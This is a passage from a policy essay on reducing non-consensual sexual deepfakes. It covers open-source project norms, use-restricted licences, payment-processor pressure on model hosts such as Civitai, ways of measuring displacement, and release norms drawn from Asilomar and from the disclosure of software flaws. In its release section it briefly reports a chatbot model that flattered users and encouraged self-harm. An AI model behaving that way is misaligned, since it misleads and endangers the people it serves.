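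Sometimes the leaders found out anyway, because the program can send its developers a report when it crashes, and some reports showed that the user was making pornography. One leader tried not to read those details and focused on the fault instead. He admitted that he could be expected to ban such users on sight, but the reports helped him improve the software. Open-source programmers are good at catching faults in code, since anyone can inspect it and see who wrote each line. This scrutiny doesn't help when the code works perfectly and the harm comes from how someone uses it.

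### People who build model variants

Most people who make variants of image models write little code of their own. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 such creators in the United States for *Policy or Community?*. For 17 of them, making variants was a hobby alongside another job.

All 19 accepted that models which produce child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm once released, and 12 wanted hosting sites to take firm action against them. Seven objected to strict rules on creators because they couldn't be sure that the model they had started from was safe and couldn't see what users did with their own models. One had found pornographic images that someone had made with his model against his wishes. Another said he was responsible for building a model safely, but users should be responsible for how they used it, a milder version of the neutral-tool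 defence.

Creators learned their sense of responsibility largely from each other. Seventeen relied on a creator community, mostly through Discord chat servers, where members recommended models to build on and tested each other's drafts. Several said they put their community's rules ahead of the hosting site's guidelines, which they found vague and hard to apply. For example, a site might tell creators to "take care" not to include certain material in their training pictures without showing them how.

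The communities' rules mainly protected their own members. A creator who copied someone else's model without credit could lose membership, and one interviewee called being flagged by the community a "big step that nobody is ready to take." By contrast, the communities did not strictly enforce rules against models for explicit material unless a member was hurt. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a single interviewee, so it may not be typical. If it is, these groups already have an effective way to shame people, but they use it to punish plagiarism and not to protect the women in the pictures.

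Reputation also shaped what creators wanted from "responsible AI" tools. The researchers showed them designs for a form disclosing which models and data a variant came from, and for a marker on generated images that linked back to the model. The designs were meant to make models more transparent, but many creators saw them as protection against blame for what users did, or as advertising. One hoped the marker would help people discover his work, and another compared it to a brand logo. Some did not want to reveal all their sources. The creators were reacting to prototypes and may behave differently with a finished tool, but campaigners who offer a "responsible builder" badge should expect people to want it for publicity.

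Audiences can also reward bad conduct. One creator said that users wanted sexually offensive models because "ethics are boring", so people kept making them. Another warned that the community took new rules very personally. The researchers concluded that creators might move to another site if a host changed its policies abruptly.

The interviewees had volunteered to talk to academics, and Kang and colleagues noticed in trial interviews that people tended to give respectable answers about responsibility. Builders who specialise in models of real women's faces are unlikely to have come forward. The findings are therefore a better guide to the large group of hobbyists around such builders than to the builders themselves. Those hobbyists could refuse to praise or help the builders.

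### Writing the norm into a licence

Chat-room rules don't cover what people do with a program after they download it, so some developers put restrictions on use in its licence. The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The research project BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a licence that forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Use-restricted licences commonly require anyone who builds a product on the model to pass the restrictions on to their own users.

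Free-software advocates object, in principle and in practice, to licences that forbid harmful uses. Widder's Stack Overflow essay *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* summarises their case. The Free Software Foundation argues that a licence should not forbid even torture, because it thinks such a term would be unenforceable. If it were enforceable, the Foundation argues, other developers would add their own causes, such as opposition to meat production or war, until nobody could comply with all the licences in a product and people turned to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

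Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the Ethical Source movement, defends developers' freedom to decide what their work is used for. She accepts that fewer people may adopt a project whose licence restricts its use, but thinks developers should judge success by its effect on people's lives. She also expects these licences to influence companies more than anonymous users, because company lawyers read them carefully. Widder concludes that a licence may make some harmful uses less likely or harder without preventing them all, much as security measures reduce the chance of an attack.

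Widder's view is reasonable for additive harms, but a licence would do little to prevent a weakest-link harm, which depends on the person least likely to obey the licence.

Hundreds of incompatible causes have not appeared in licences so far, despite fears that they would. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, found that most licences draw on a list of about 25 restrictions, often in similar words. They also ran a free website where developers could assemble a licence from such clauses, and people made 308 licences in 14 months.

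Adoption of use-restricted licences is substantial but limited. McDuff and colleagues found that nearly 650,000 of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence. Use-restricted licences covered 12.1% of those, or fewer than one in 20 of all the models, while standard open-source licences covered 61.5%. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that the use-restricted share grew from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The two counts may not be comparable, but they give no sign that the share is still rising. Some large developers have also changed their licensing. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then went back. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but not of R1, which followed it.

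Developers rarely carry the restrictions over when they build a model into other software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, the kind that typically restricts use, the project using it also had one in only 0.4% of cases. Nearly all the others had permissive licences, which allow almost anything. Overall, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the terms of the model's licence.

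The 35.5% figure depends on how strictly one reads the licences. A project may lawfully put its own code under a different licence if it passes on the model's restrictions, and Jewitt and colleagues wrote rules to detect projects that had not passed them on. A European Commission tool built for ordinary software licences would have flagged only 3.2% of the links. A project can also break a licence without using the model harmfully, as when a student's homework program omits Stability AI's terms.

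Developers also neglect licences that carry no ethical restrictions. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, studied models with permissive licences, which require little more than including a copy of the licence and the author's copyright notice. They found that 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text, and where a model did have the right documents, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Developers seem to be careless about all licences, not hostile to use restrictions in particular. They can do better, since 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same study had complete documents for their own code, where programmers have long expected to find them.

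This loss limits any expressive effect a licence might have. A restriction can only influence developers who see it, and most restrictions are dropped the first time the work is passed on.

Model makers have almost never enforced their terms against misuse. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of none that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over misuse, although companies had suspended some accounts. They thought non-consensual sexual images offered perfect test cases, since many people were making them even though image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always came with terms that would prohibit them. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a model maker, sued over such images, under consumer-protection law.

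Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies would struggle to enforce their licence terms in court. A licence normally works by giving permission to copy something that copyright protects, and a model's weights are probably too functional for copyright to protect. A company might rely on contract law instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. They don't entirely regret this, because the same terms can obstruct safety research and competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

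Little seems to have changed since. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), published in July, reports that responsible-AI licences still lack legal precedents and reliable enforcement, and warns that developers may wrongly assume that users are obeying them. In February, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also said that the enforceability of such terms is often limited. Before suing, a developer would have to find the offender, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers can't observe or trace how people use a model once its weights are public. In the deterrence formula, p is therefore close to zero for an anonymous user. It is higher for a large company, because journalists, rivals and its own employees may notice a breach.

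### How fast projects made rules about AI-written code

Programmers who say they can't control how people use their software have been quick to set rules for contributing to it. Since coding assistants became common, the volunteers who run popular projects have received floods of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Many look plausible but prove worthless on careful reading. For *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) collected 281 policies on AI-assisted contributions, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub.

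| What the 281 policies do | Share |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Expect contributors to review, understand or test what they submit | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose that they used AI | 48.8% |
| Forbid AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |

The typical policy allows AI tools, regulates how contributors use them, and sets penalties. The researchers counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work, including 91 threats to close pull requests with little or no review and 39 threats to ban people. Three projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, threaten to denounce offenders publicly. Other projects can also consult Ghostty's list of bad contributors.

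Hora and colleagues also followed 92 separate policy files over time. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had revised about half by the time of the study, which was published in September. When they explained a change, it was usually to raise quality standards or tighten disclosure rules.

This speed undermines the claim that open-source communities can't set rules without destroying themselves. Banning AI-written code also risks a fork, and 42 projects accepted that risk. The difference from sexual deepfakes, which hurt strangers, is that worthless pull requests waste the maintainers' own time. The creators Kang describes punish plagiarism for a similar reason.

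The comparison has limits. The researchers found no policy in about seven in eight of the most popular projects, and nobody has shown that the policies reduce bad contributions. A rule about contributions also doesn't restrict Freedom 0, because people whose code a project rejects can still run the program as they like. That may be why so few developers object to such rules on principle, and it suggests that a campaign should ask for rules that don't limit how people run the software.

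### Steps for a campaign inside a project

A campaign should begin by asking contributors in an anonymous survey what they think the project owes people harmed by its software, and how they think other contributors would answer. None of the studies above measured both. If most members privately want a rule but assume the others are committed to Freedom 0, publishing the results may be enough to start the discussion.

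The proposal should then come from someone whose code the others rely on. Leaders of the face-swapping project earned their position by improving the software or making impressive deepfakes with it, and an outside campaigner has done neither. Outsiders can supply evidence, including testimony from victims willing to give it. Widder and colleagues suggest teaching users about the harm to victims, since users who never visit a project's forums may not have thought about it.

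Campaigners should first ask for rules about what the project itself does. A short policy might say that members will not help anyone make sexual images of a real person without consent, will not accept features designed for that, and will ban people who ask for either. It should cover images that the maker intends to keep private, because some developers see no harm in those. It should also settle in advance what leaders do when a crash report reveals abuse, so that one volunteer doesn't have to choose between a ban and a bug fix. The policy is best kept in a separate file beside the code, with the penalties spelled out, as in many of the new AI policies.

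Outside pressure can help if it is fair. GitHub's login requirement gave the face-swapping project's leaders a reason to act and a list of conditions for lifting it. Campaigners should ask platforms to publish such conditions and apply them to the worst projects first, or the members who complied will feel foolish.

Technical restrictions can follow once members support them. A default filter that takes some skill to remove would deter casual users without changing the licence. The leaders should announce it as a trial and track how many people move to a fork. If most do, the fear of forking was justified, and the project can reverse the change.

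New projects should choose their licence before they accept outside contributions, since changing it later may need every contributor's consent. A use-restricted licence is worth considering for a model that companies will use. Its restrictions should come from the standard clauses, so that lawyers recognise them, and the full text should be kept with the model's files, where the next developer might see it. If a tool's likely abusers are anonymous, its developers would do better to spend the effort on moderation and filters.

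A campaign could appeal to the desire for credit among people who build model variants. Communities that already expel members for copying each other's work could also treat an unauthorised model of a real woman's face as theft of her likeness. Well-known builders could refuse to let their models be merged into such variants, or at least refuse to link to them. A badge for responsible builders should depend on something other people can check, such as whether the builder has published models of real people, because many builders will display the badge as advertising.

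Public blacklists like Ghostty's are riskier when used against people who make sexual deepfakes. Being banned for bad code hurts a person's pride a little, but someone wrongly listed as a deepfake maker could lose a job. A guilty person can also return under a new name.

Campaigners also need to measure whether any of this works. The number of requests for help that moderators refuse is easy to count, but it will also fall if people simply learn not to ask, even if misuse continues. Downloads of unfiltered forks and the number of models of real people that community members publish are better measures because they are harder to hide.

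## Pressing the sites that host models

Project rules and licences affect only developers who choose to follow them. A campaign can instead press the few companies that store models and show them to the public. Thousands of people build models of real people's faces, often anonymously, but most want others to find and use their work.

### What a host controls, and who controls the host

A hosting site decides what people may upload, which search terms work, which sample pictures appear beside a model and which models rank highest. Some sites also run models on their own computers, so visitors can make pictures in a browser, and some handle tips and paid requests. A change to any of these affects everyone on the site at once. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a small number of models account for a disproportionate share of explicit AI videos, and that people get variants of those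 models largely from a few sites. Pressing a handful of hosts could therefore affect much of the supply.

Hosts depend on other companies. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that people were using Civitai to make images that could count as child abuse material. OctoML, the cloud company that generated images for the site, first promised new safeguards, then stopped working with Civitai within days, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

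Model developers can also restrict what a host offers. In July 2025 Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai withdrew Stability AI's main models from its image generator, as Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) explains. The terms constrained Civitai because it was a company with something to lose, though terms of use seldom restrain anonymous hobbyists.

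Payment companies probably have the most influence over these sites, because a site that can't take cards can't sell memberships or virtual currency. Investors could also apply pressure. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Civitai, but the pressure that changed the site seems to have come from elsewhere.

### The trade before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted add-on models with the site's own flag for models of real people and found 33,804, about 15% of all add-on models on Civitai. The two totals are similar even though the methods differ, which makes both more convincing.

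*Deepfakes on Demand* examined 2,083 models of identifiable people, built on two popular families of image generator, and found that 96% were of women. The "celebrity" tag was used loosely. Over 1,000 of the models with that tag also had a tag for Instagram, and one was of a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. One account posted 975 of them, and half the accounts posted only one. Tips to all the makers totaled about $1,500, so few can have done it for the tips.

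Civitai's rules at the time forbade sexual pictures of real people on the site, but not models of those people. 404 Media found that users would download a model of a woman and another of a sexual act, combine them on their own computers and post the results elsewhere. The rule kept such pictures off Civitai but did not stop people from making them. Civitai was stricter about photorealistic depictions of children, which it banned, and *Deepfakes on Demand* found no models designed to produce them.

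The paid requests, or bounties, show what users wanted but couldn't already find. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 (6.7%) were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit, though a model requested with an innocent picture can still produce an explicit one.

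The most active 20% of the users who asked for real people posted 56% of those requests. The equivalent figure was 53% for all non-explicit requests and 49% for explicit ones, so requests for real people were only slightly more concentrated. Reviewing only the most active users would have saved effort but missed 44% of the requests for real people.

Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for real people, saying that it allowed only "worksafe" images and explaining how the person depicted could have the request removed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones (14 of 24). The second figure is imprecise because the sample is so small, but the notice was missing more often from the requests that most clearly broke the rules. In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for real people, but users kept posting them.

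### How payment companies forced the change

404 Media had been reporting on Civitai since 2023, and the site had changed its rules several times. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It restricted models of real people less severely, making them harder to find and stopping people from earning money with them.

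This did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor, which the site did not name. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai had to stop taking cards on 23 May, so users could no longer buy its virtual currency or start memberships.

On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says it had to be finished that week. The ban covers harmless portraits as well as suggestive ones, and it includes fan art of a film character if the actor is recognisable, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. The announcement also mentions the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week.

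A year and a half of embarrassing news coverage led Civitai to adopt partial rules, which it enforced unevenly, but losing card payments led it to impose a total ban within days. The coverage may have contributed to the ban by making the payment companies nervous. The new laws came at the same time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the coverage and the lost payments.

Pressure on Civitai led many of its users and builders to move to Tensor.Art, a similar site, according to 404 Media (2025). Tensor.Art depended on card payments too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July 2025 Tensor.Art announced it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of payment companies.

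### What Hugging Face did with the banned models

Civitai's users started saving models as soon as the site mentioned pressure from payment companies, and over 100 people joined a chat server to do this. Civitai removed many models sooner than they expected, and one user complained that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up."

They uploaded much of what they had saved to Hugging Face, which hosted over 5,000 of the banned models by July. *Deepfakes on Demand* had found only 197 models of real people there in December 2024, though it counted only models in regular use from two model families.

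Hugging Face's policy already forbade sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and in 2024 a group of its executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in Teen Vogue. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the deepfake porn models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's story, and that a public search tool made them easy to find. After Transformer sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, and it did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of the models.

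Payment pressure is probably weaker on Hugging Face, which serves the whole AI industry and had Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors. But companies like these care about their reputations, and Hugging Face had publicly committed itself to the norm. A campaign can cite that commitment and ask why the company tolerates conduct its own executives condemned.

### The position in late 2026

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the rules of eight large sites that share image models. Seven publish a content policy, and all seven now restrict models of real people. The eighth, an archive that lists copies of models from other sites, has no policy. It listed 8,318 models that broke the other sites' rules, including 997 (12%) that Civitai had removed but that anyone could still get through the archive.

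Enforcement is much patchier. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European watchdog AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face, using an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven undressed her after one plain request. Hugging Face lets users publish such apps as "Spaces", which run in a browser. An audit of nearly 500 Spaces found that only 3% showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced, and none checked what users asked for.

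AI Forensics also published its own apps, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what people requested. Of those requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or sexualise a person. These users were looking for a free image editor on one site and do not represent the public, but the results suggest that demand continued after Civitai's ban.

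These apps also weaken the ban in a way its supporters could hardly have prevented. They need only a photograph, so they would still work if every model of a real person were removed.

The report soon led Senator Margaret Hassan to write to Hugging Face. Her letter, on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked how the company reviews apps, how many it had removed and how a victim can report one. The company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' safeguards but said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. A week after the letter, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such pictures. Both claims could be true, because testing an app before listing it does not require monitoring every request. A campaign should therefore ask for the testing.

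Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. WIRED found that Hugging Face still hosted models that could make sexualised images of named celebrities and politicians, as well as pages promoting nudifying tools.

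*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the same habit at that site, which removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, so campaigners now have a much larger company to address. Nvidia has more reputation to lose, but it may also find complaints about a subsidiary easier to ignore.

### Norm or access

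Civitai's ban seems to have changed people's access to likeness models more than their views on whether the models were wrong. In its announcement, Civitai said the decision "wasn't made lightly", referred to "the value of likeness content" and promised to work on ways to verify consent so that such models might return. Tensor.Art called its limits temporary. In a Telegram group for making non-consensual pornography, members urged each other to download what they could, and one prolific maker complained that the removals affected him.

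A few Civitai users already seemed to hold the norm. Ghosh and colleagues describe a request that other users questioned on ethical grounds in the comments. The poster replied that the woman was their wife. Whether or not that was true, the reply implied that her consent mattered.

How a host explains a ban may determine whether the ban influences such people. A host that says "Our payment partner insists" implies that an outsider imposed a rule the site doesn't believe in, which invites users to get round it. "She didn't agree to this" is a reason that many users may already accept. This explanation is free to give, so campaigners should ask for it along with the ban, although no one has tested whether it makes a difference.

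It may also help that every large host with a policy now has a similar rule. A host that acts alone can expect to lose users to its rivals, much as the leaders of the face-swapping project feared a fork, but it has less to lose if the others act too. Uneven enforcement brings the problem back, because a host that removes banned models can lose users to one that keeps them.

### Measuring displacement

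The simplest measure of displacement is the proportion of the lost activity that reappears elsewhere:

D = (extra downloads at other sites) / (downloads lost at the site that acted).

Researchers have to compare both numbers with what they would have been without the ban. Criminologists use a similar ratio to judge whether policing one street sends burglars to the next.

Up to the end of 2024, people downloaded celebrity models from Civitai about 570,000 times a month on average. Suppose the ban reduced this to zero but caused 200,000 more downloads of such models a month elsewhere. Then D, the ratio of downloads gained elsewhere to downloads lost on Civitai, is 0.35, and total downloads fall by 370,000 a month, or 65%. If D is 1, the ban only moved the activity. D can exceed 1 if news of the ban attracts new users.

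Nobody seems to have published D for Civitai, and the existing figures are easy to misread. In data running to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found 935 models on the eight sites that openly offered to imitate real people. This total is a minimum, because they searched for 99 keywords and counted only models that advertised a harmful use. It therefore doesn't establish a 97% fall from the 34,439 on one site in 2024. A ban also gives uploaders a reason to leave names out of their descriptions, which lowers the count even if people use the models as much as before.

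The archive's 12% is also a poor guide to what share of banned models survived. It is the share of the archive's harmful models that Civitai had removed. Calculating the share that survived would require the total number of models Civitai removed, which only Civitai knows.

Wang and colleagues also describe a rapid migration to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Copies added to the archive that day made up nearly half the harmful models that appeared across the eight sites that month. But the number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so builders had stayed there while somebody copied their work in bulk. Most of these models had nothing to do with real people, so the figures are weak evidence about the later ban on likenesses.

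Several imperfect measures together would be more useful than one.

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real people listed on each site | Supply | Sites hold copies of the same model, and uploaders can hide its purpose |
| Downloads per month | How many people obtain a model | Civitai publishes lifetime totals and Hugging Face monthly ones, and one download can produce unlimited pictures |
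| Share of a fixed list of models that a beginner can find in ten minutes | How much harder access has become | It misses private groups |
| Requests sent to researchers' own test apps | Demand | Only people who choose that app appear |
| Victims' reports to helplines | Harm | Reports rise when more victims hear of the helpline |

The third measure would need no data from the host. Before a ban takes effect, researchers could list 200 models of real people, keep the names confidential and record how many a person with no special knowledge can find through ordinary searches. Repeating the test each month, without downloading anything, would show how much the ban had reduced access and how fast archives and search tools were restoring it.

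Making models harder to find can reduce harm even if every file survives. As a hypothetical example, 1,000 people a month would use a model of a real woman if they came across one, and 900 of them find one on a popular site. After the site bans these models, only 300 are determined enough to join a chat server or learn how an archive works. The number of people making pictures falls by two-thirds. Because each picture adds to the harm, much of the harm is prevented too, unless those 300 are the heaviest users. A search tool for the archive might raise the number to 600.

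Archivists also don't save models at random. The 5,000 on Hugging Face were about 15% of the number counted on Civitai a few months earlier, but the 100 most popular celebrity models, 0.3% of that number, had accounted for nearly 10% of downloads. Archivists who saved popular models first would therefore have preserved those responsible for more than 15% of downloads, and the models lost would be mostly of less famous women. Losing those models could be the ban's most valuable effect, because women with a few thousand followers usually don't have lawyers to pursue a deepfake, as film stars do.

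Hosts cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a good graphics card can quickly train a new model of a face. Bans therefore work best against people who would not bother to train a model themselves.

Hosts have an easier task than the number of files suggests, because relatively few accounts upload them. The archive in Wang and colleagues' study relied partly on files stored on Hugging Face, and 424 accounts had uploaded all the files they traced there. Hugging Face is large enough to review that many accounts. Four-fifths of the collections holding these files had no description or an empty one, which made them harder for moderators to notice. Wang and colleagues also suggest that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, so that other sites can identify the same files. Someone can defeat an exact fingerprint by altering the file slightly,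 but people who re-upload thousands of files may not bother.

### Objections to payment pressure

A payment company that cuts off a website is making a decision about speech, but it isn't accountable to voters and doesn't have to publish its reasons or hear an appeal. Civitai's ban also went well beyond the law, since the Take It Down Act doesn't cover models or ordinary portraits of actors. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes.

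Payment companies also have their own priorities. In its first round of changes, Civitai removed all fictional fetish content but only made models of real women harder to find and stopped them from earning money. Someone mainly concerned with consent would have done the opposite. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe refused to serve lawful adult performers while processing payments for sites that produced AI pornography of people without their consent.

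These are good reasons for campaigners to be careful about what they request, but not reasons to leave payment companies alone. The companies already decide whom to serve, and without pressure they will follow their own sense of what is embarrassing. A campaign can ask for a narrow rule that bars sites from offering sexual images of real people without their consent, or tools designed to make them. It can also ask the companies to publish the rule, warn a site before cutting it off and let the site appeal. A campaign that asks them to act against "AI porn" in general will hurt people who draw imaginary characters or sell pictures of themselves.

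Lawmakers could settle the matter more fairly, but an American law was signed only a year and a half after the first reports about Civitai's paid requests, and that law doesn't cover the models. Private pressure is quick and can be reversed if it proves mistaken.

The loss of satire is harder to answer. A ban on every likeness removes a model that puts a president in a cartoon along with one meant for pornography. Judging case by case is also risky. Hugging Face removed several models that made the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, sing, but kept similar ones of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. China was blocking the site at the time, which the company called "regrettable". One of its co-founders said that a removed model broke the terms of the software it was built on, and that impersonation without consent was against Hugging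 Face's own rules. Both reasons may be sincere, but the rule against impersonation applied equally to the Biden models.

The ban mainly affects people without the skill or patience to build a model, since a skilled satirist or abuser can make a new one in 15 minutes and post the results anywhere. Among those searching for models of real people, far more seem to want sexual pictures of women than political cartoons. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 were of women, and *Deepfakes on Demand*, which sorted the models into groups, had no group for politicians.

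An exception for politicians in office would protect most satire, but it would leave women in politics exposed, since people can also use a model of a minister's face to make pornography of her. A host could reduce that risk by running such models only on its own computers, with a filter, instead of offering them for download.

Requiring proof of consent would protect more of the lawful work. *Deepfakes on Demand* proposes that hosts require evidence of the depicted person's consent before accepting a model. An adult performer could then license her own likeness, and an actor could approve a fan project. The evidence would have to come from the person depicted. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which users said they wanted pictures of themselves or a spouse, and nobody could verify those claims.

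## Changing how developers release models

A hosting site can act only on models already published. By then the developer has taken the most important step, because people who have downloaded a model can keep it, copy it and remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated a model behind its chatbot, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

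A campaign for careful release therefore has to influence developers before they publish. Two other professions have tried to govern themselves in this way. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some of their own experiments, and security researchers have learned to withhold the details of software flaws until there is a fix.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, and put it into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that the altered bacteria would spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to avoid the most dangerous experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's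 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes an intense debate. Berg thought it turned when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The safest experiments required only a laboratory coat and a ban on eating, while the riskiest permitted ones required airlocks and showers. The participants recommended against doing certain other experiments at all.

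Scientists complied partly out of conscience, but also because funders and regulators could penalize those who did not. The journals *Science* and *Nature* spread the call. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the vast majority of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw its support from a laboratory that ignored them. The NIH had no power over companies, so the government told the drug regulator to approve products made with the technique only if their makers had followed the guidelines. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments named in the letter. A supplier of the enzymes needed for the work enclosed a printed notice that buyers must not use them for those experiments.

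Scientists also had selfish reasons to be careful. Laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill, and a lawyer at Asilomar explained how courts could hold them liable for harm to others. Many preferred NIH guidelines to the bills Congress was considering, none of which passed. The restrictions also loosened as experiments showed the dangers were small. Even so, before the guidelines appeared, the NIH's director heard that scientists were "close to mutiny".

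AI developers have fewer of these reasons. Companies pay for most of their own research, so no single funder can cut them off, and the people harmed by a model are usually strangers. A biologist who paused an experiment could do it two years later and lose little, whereas a company that waits may lose customers for good. Some money was already at stake in genetics. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how commercial hopes sharpened the dispute over safety, and Stanford University applied for a patent on gene-splicing while the pause was in force. But Genentech, the first company built on the technique, did not exist until 1976. Biologists agreed on rules before there was an industry to resist them, which AI developers can no longer do.

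### Deadlines for software flaws

In the 1990s software companies often ignored private reports of security flaws, but publishing the details helped criminals as well as users. Some researchers published anyway, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, to force companies to act. Companies called this irresponsible and occasionally went to court. In 2005 Cisco sued a researcher who had described a flaw in its routers at a conference, and in 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order that stopped three students from presenting flaws in its fare cards.

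The resulting compromise is called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, both keep it secret for a fixed period, and the finder publishes it when the repair is ready or the time runs out. CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, set a period of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero team chose 90 days in 2014 and soon annoyed Microsoft by publishing a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled repair. Google then allowed up to 14 extra days for companies that had a repair on the way.

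A disclosure deadline works because whoever finds the flaw can carry out the threat to publish it. Other incentives also had to change, and the norm took about two decades to settle. Netscape began paying for reports of flaws in 1995, and Google and Microsoft followed years later, so finders could earn money without selling to criminals. Many companies promised not to sue researchers who followed their rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith.

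As with software flaws, delaying the release of an AI model is most useful when other people can use the time to prepare. A company can repair flawed software during the 90 days, so publishing the flaw afterwards does less harm. Nobody can repair every copy of a published model, but if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, developers with early access can use it to fix their own programs before its release. A delay would do much less against sexual deepfakes, because potential victims, such as teenage girls, have nothing they could fix in the meantime.

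AI developers could copy the legal protection more easily than the deadline. Casper and colleagues point out that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to good-faith safety researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Such a promise would burden a company very little, so it would be a sensible early demand.

### From GPT-2 to voluntary commitments

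OpenAI tried staged release in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive articles. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and of shutting out academics who could have studied the risks. Two researchers from Brown University built and published their own version of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. GPT-2 turned out to be far weaker than the models that followed. It is hard to tell from the episode whether staged release works, because one would expect a lack of misuse whether the caution worked or the model was harmless. OpenAI had asked outside researchers to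 study the model during the staged release, but nobody had a task as clearly defined as a software company's duty to fix a flaw.

Staged release of weights did not become general practice. OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access to it, which served both its business and its safety concerns. Since then, companies with private models have often given users access gradually, while companies that publish weights have usually published them all at once.

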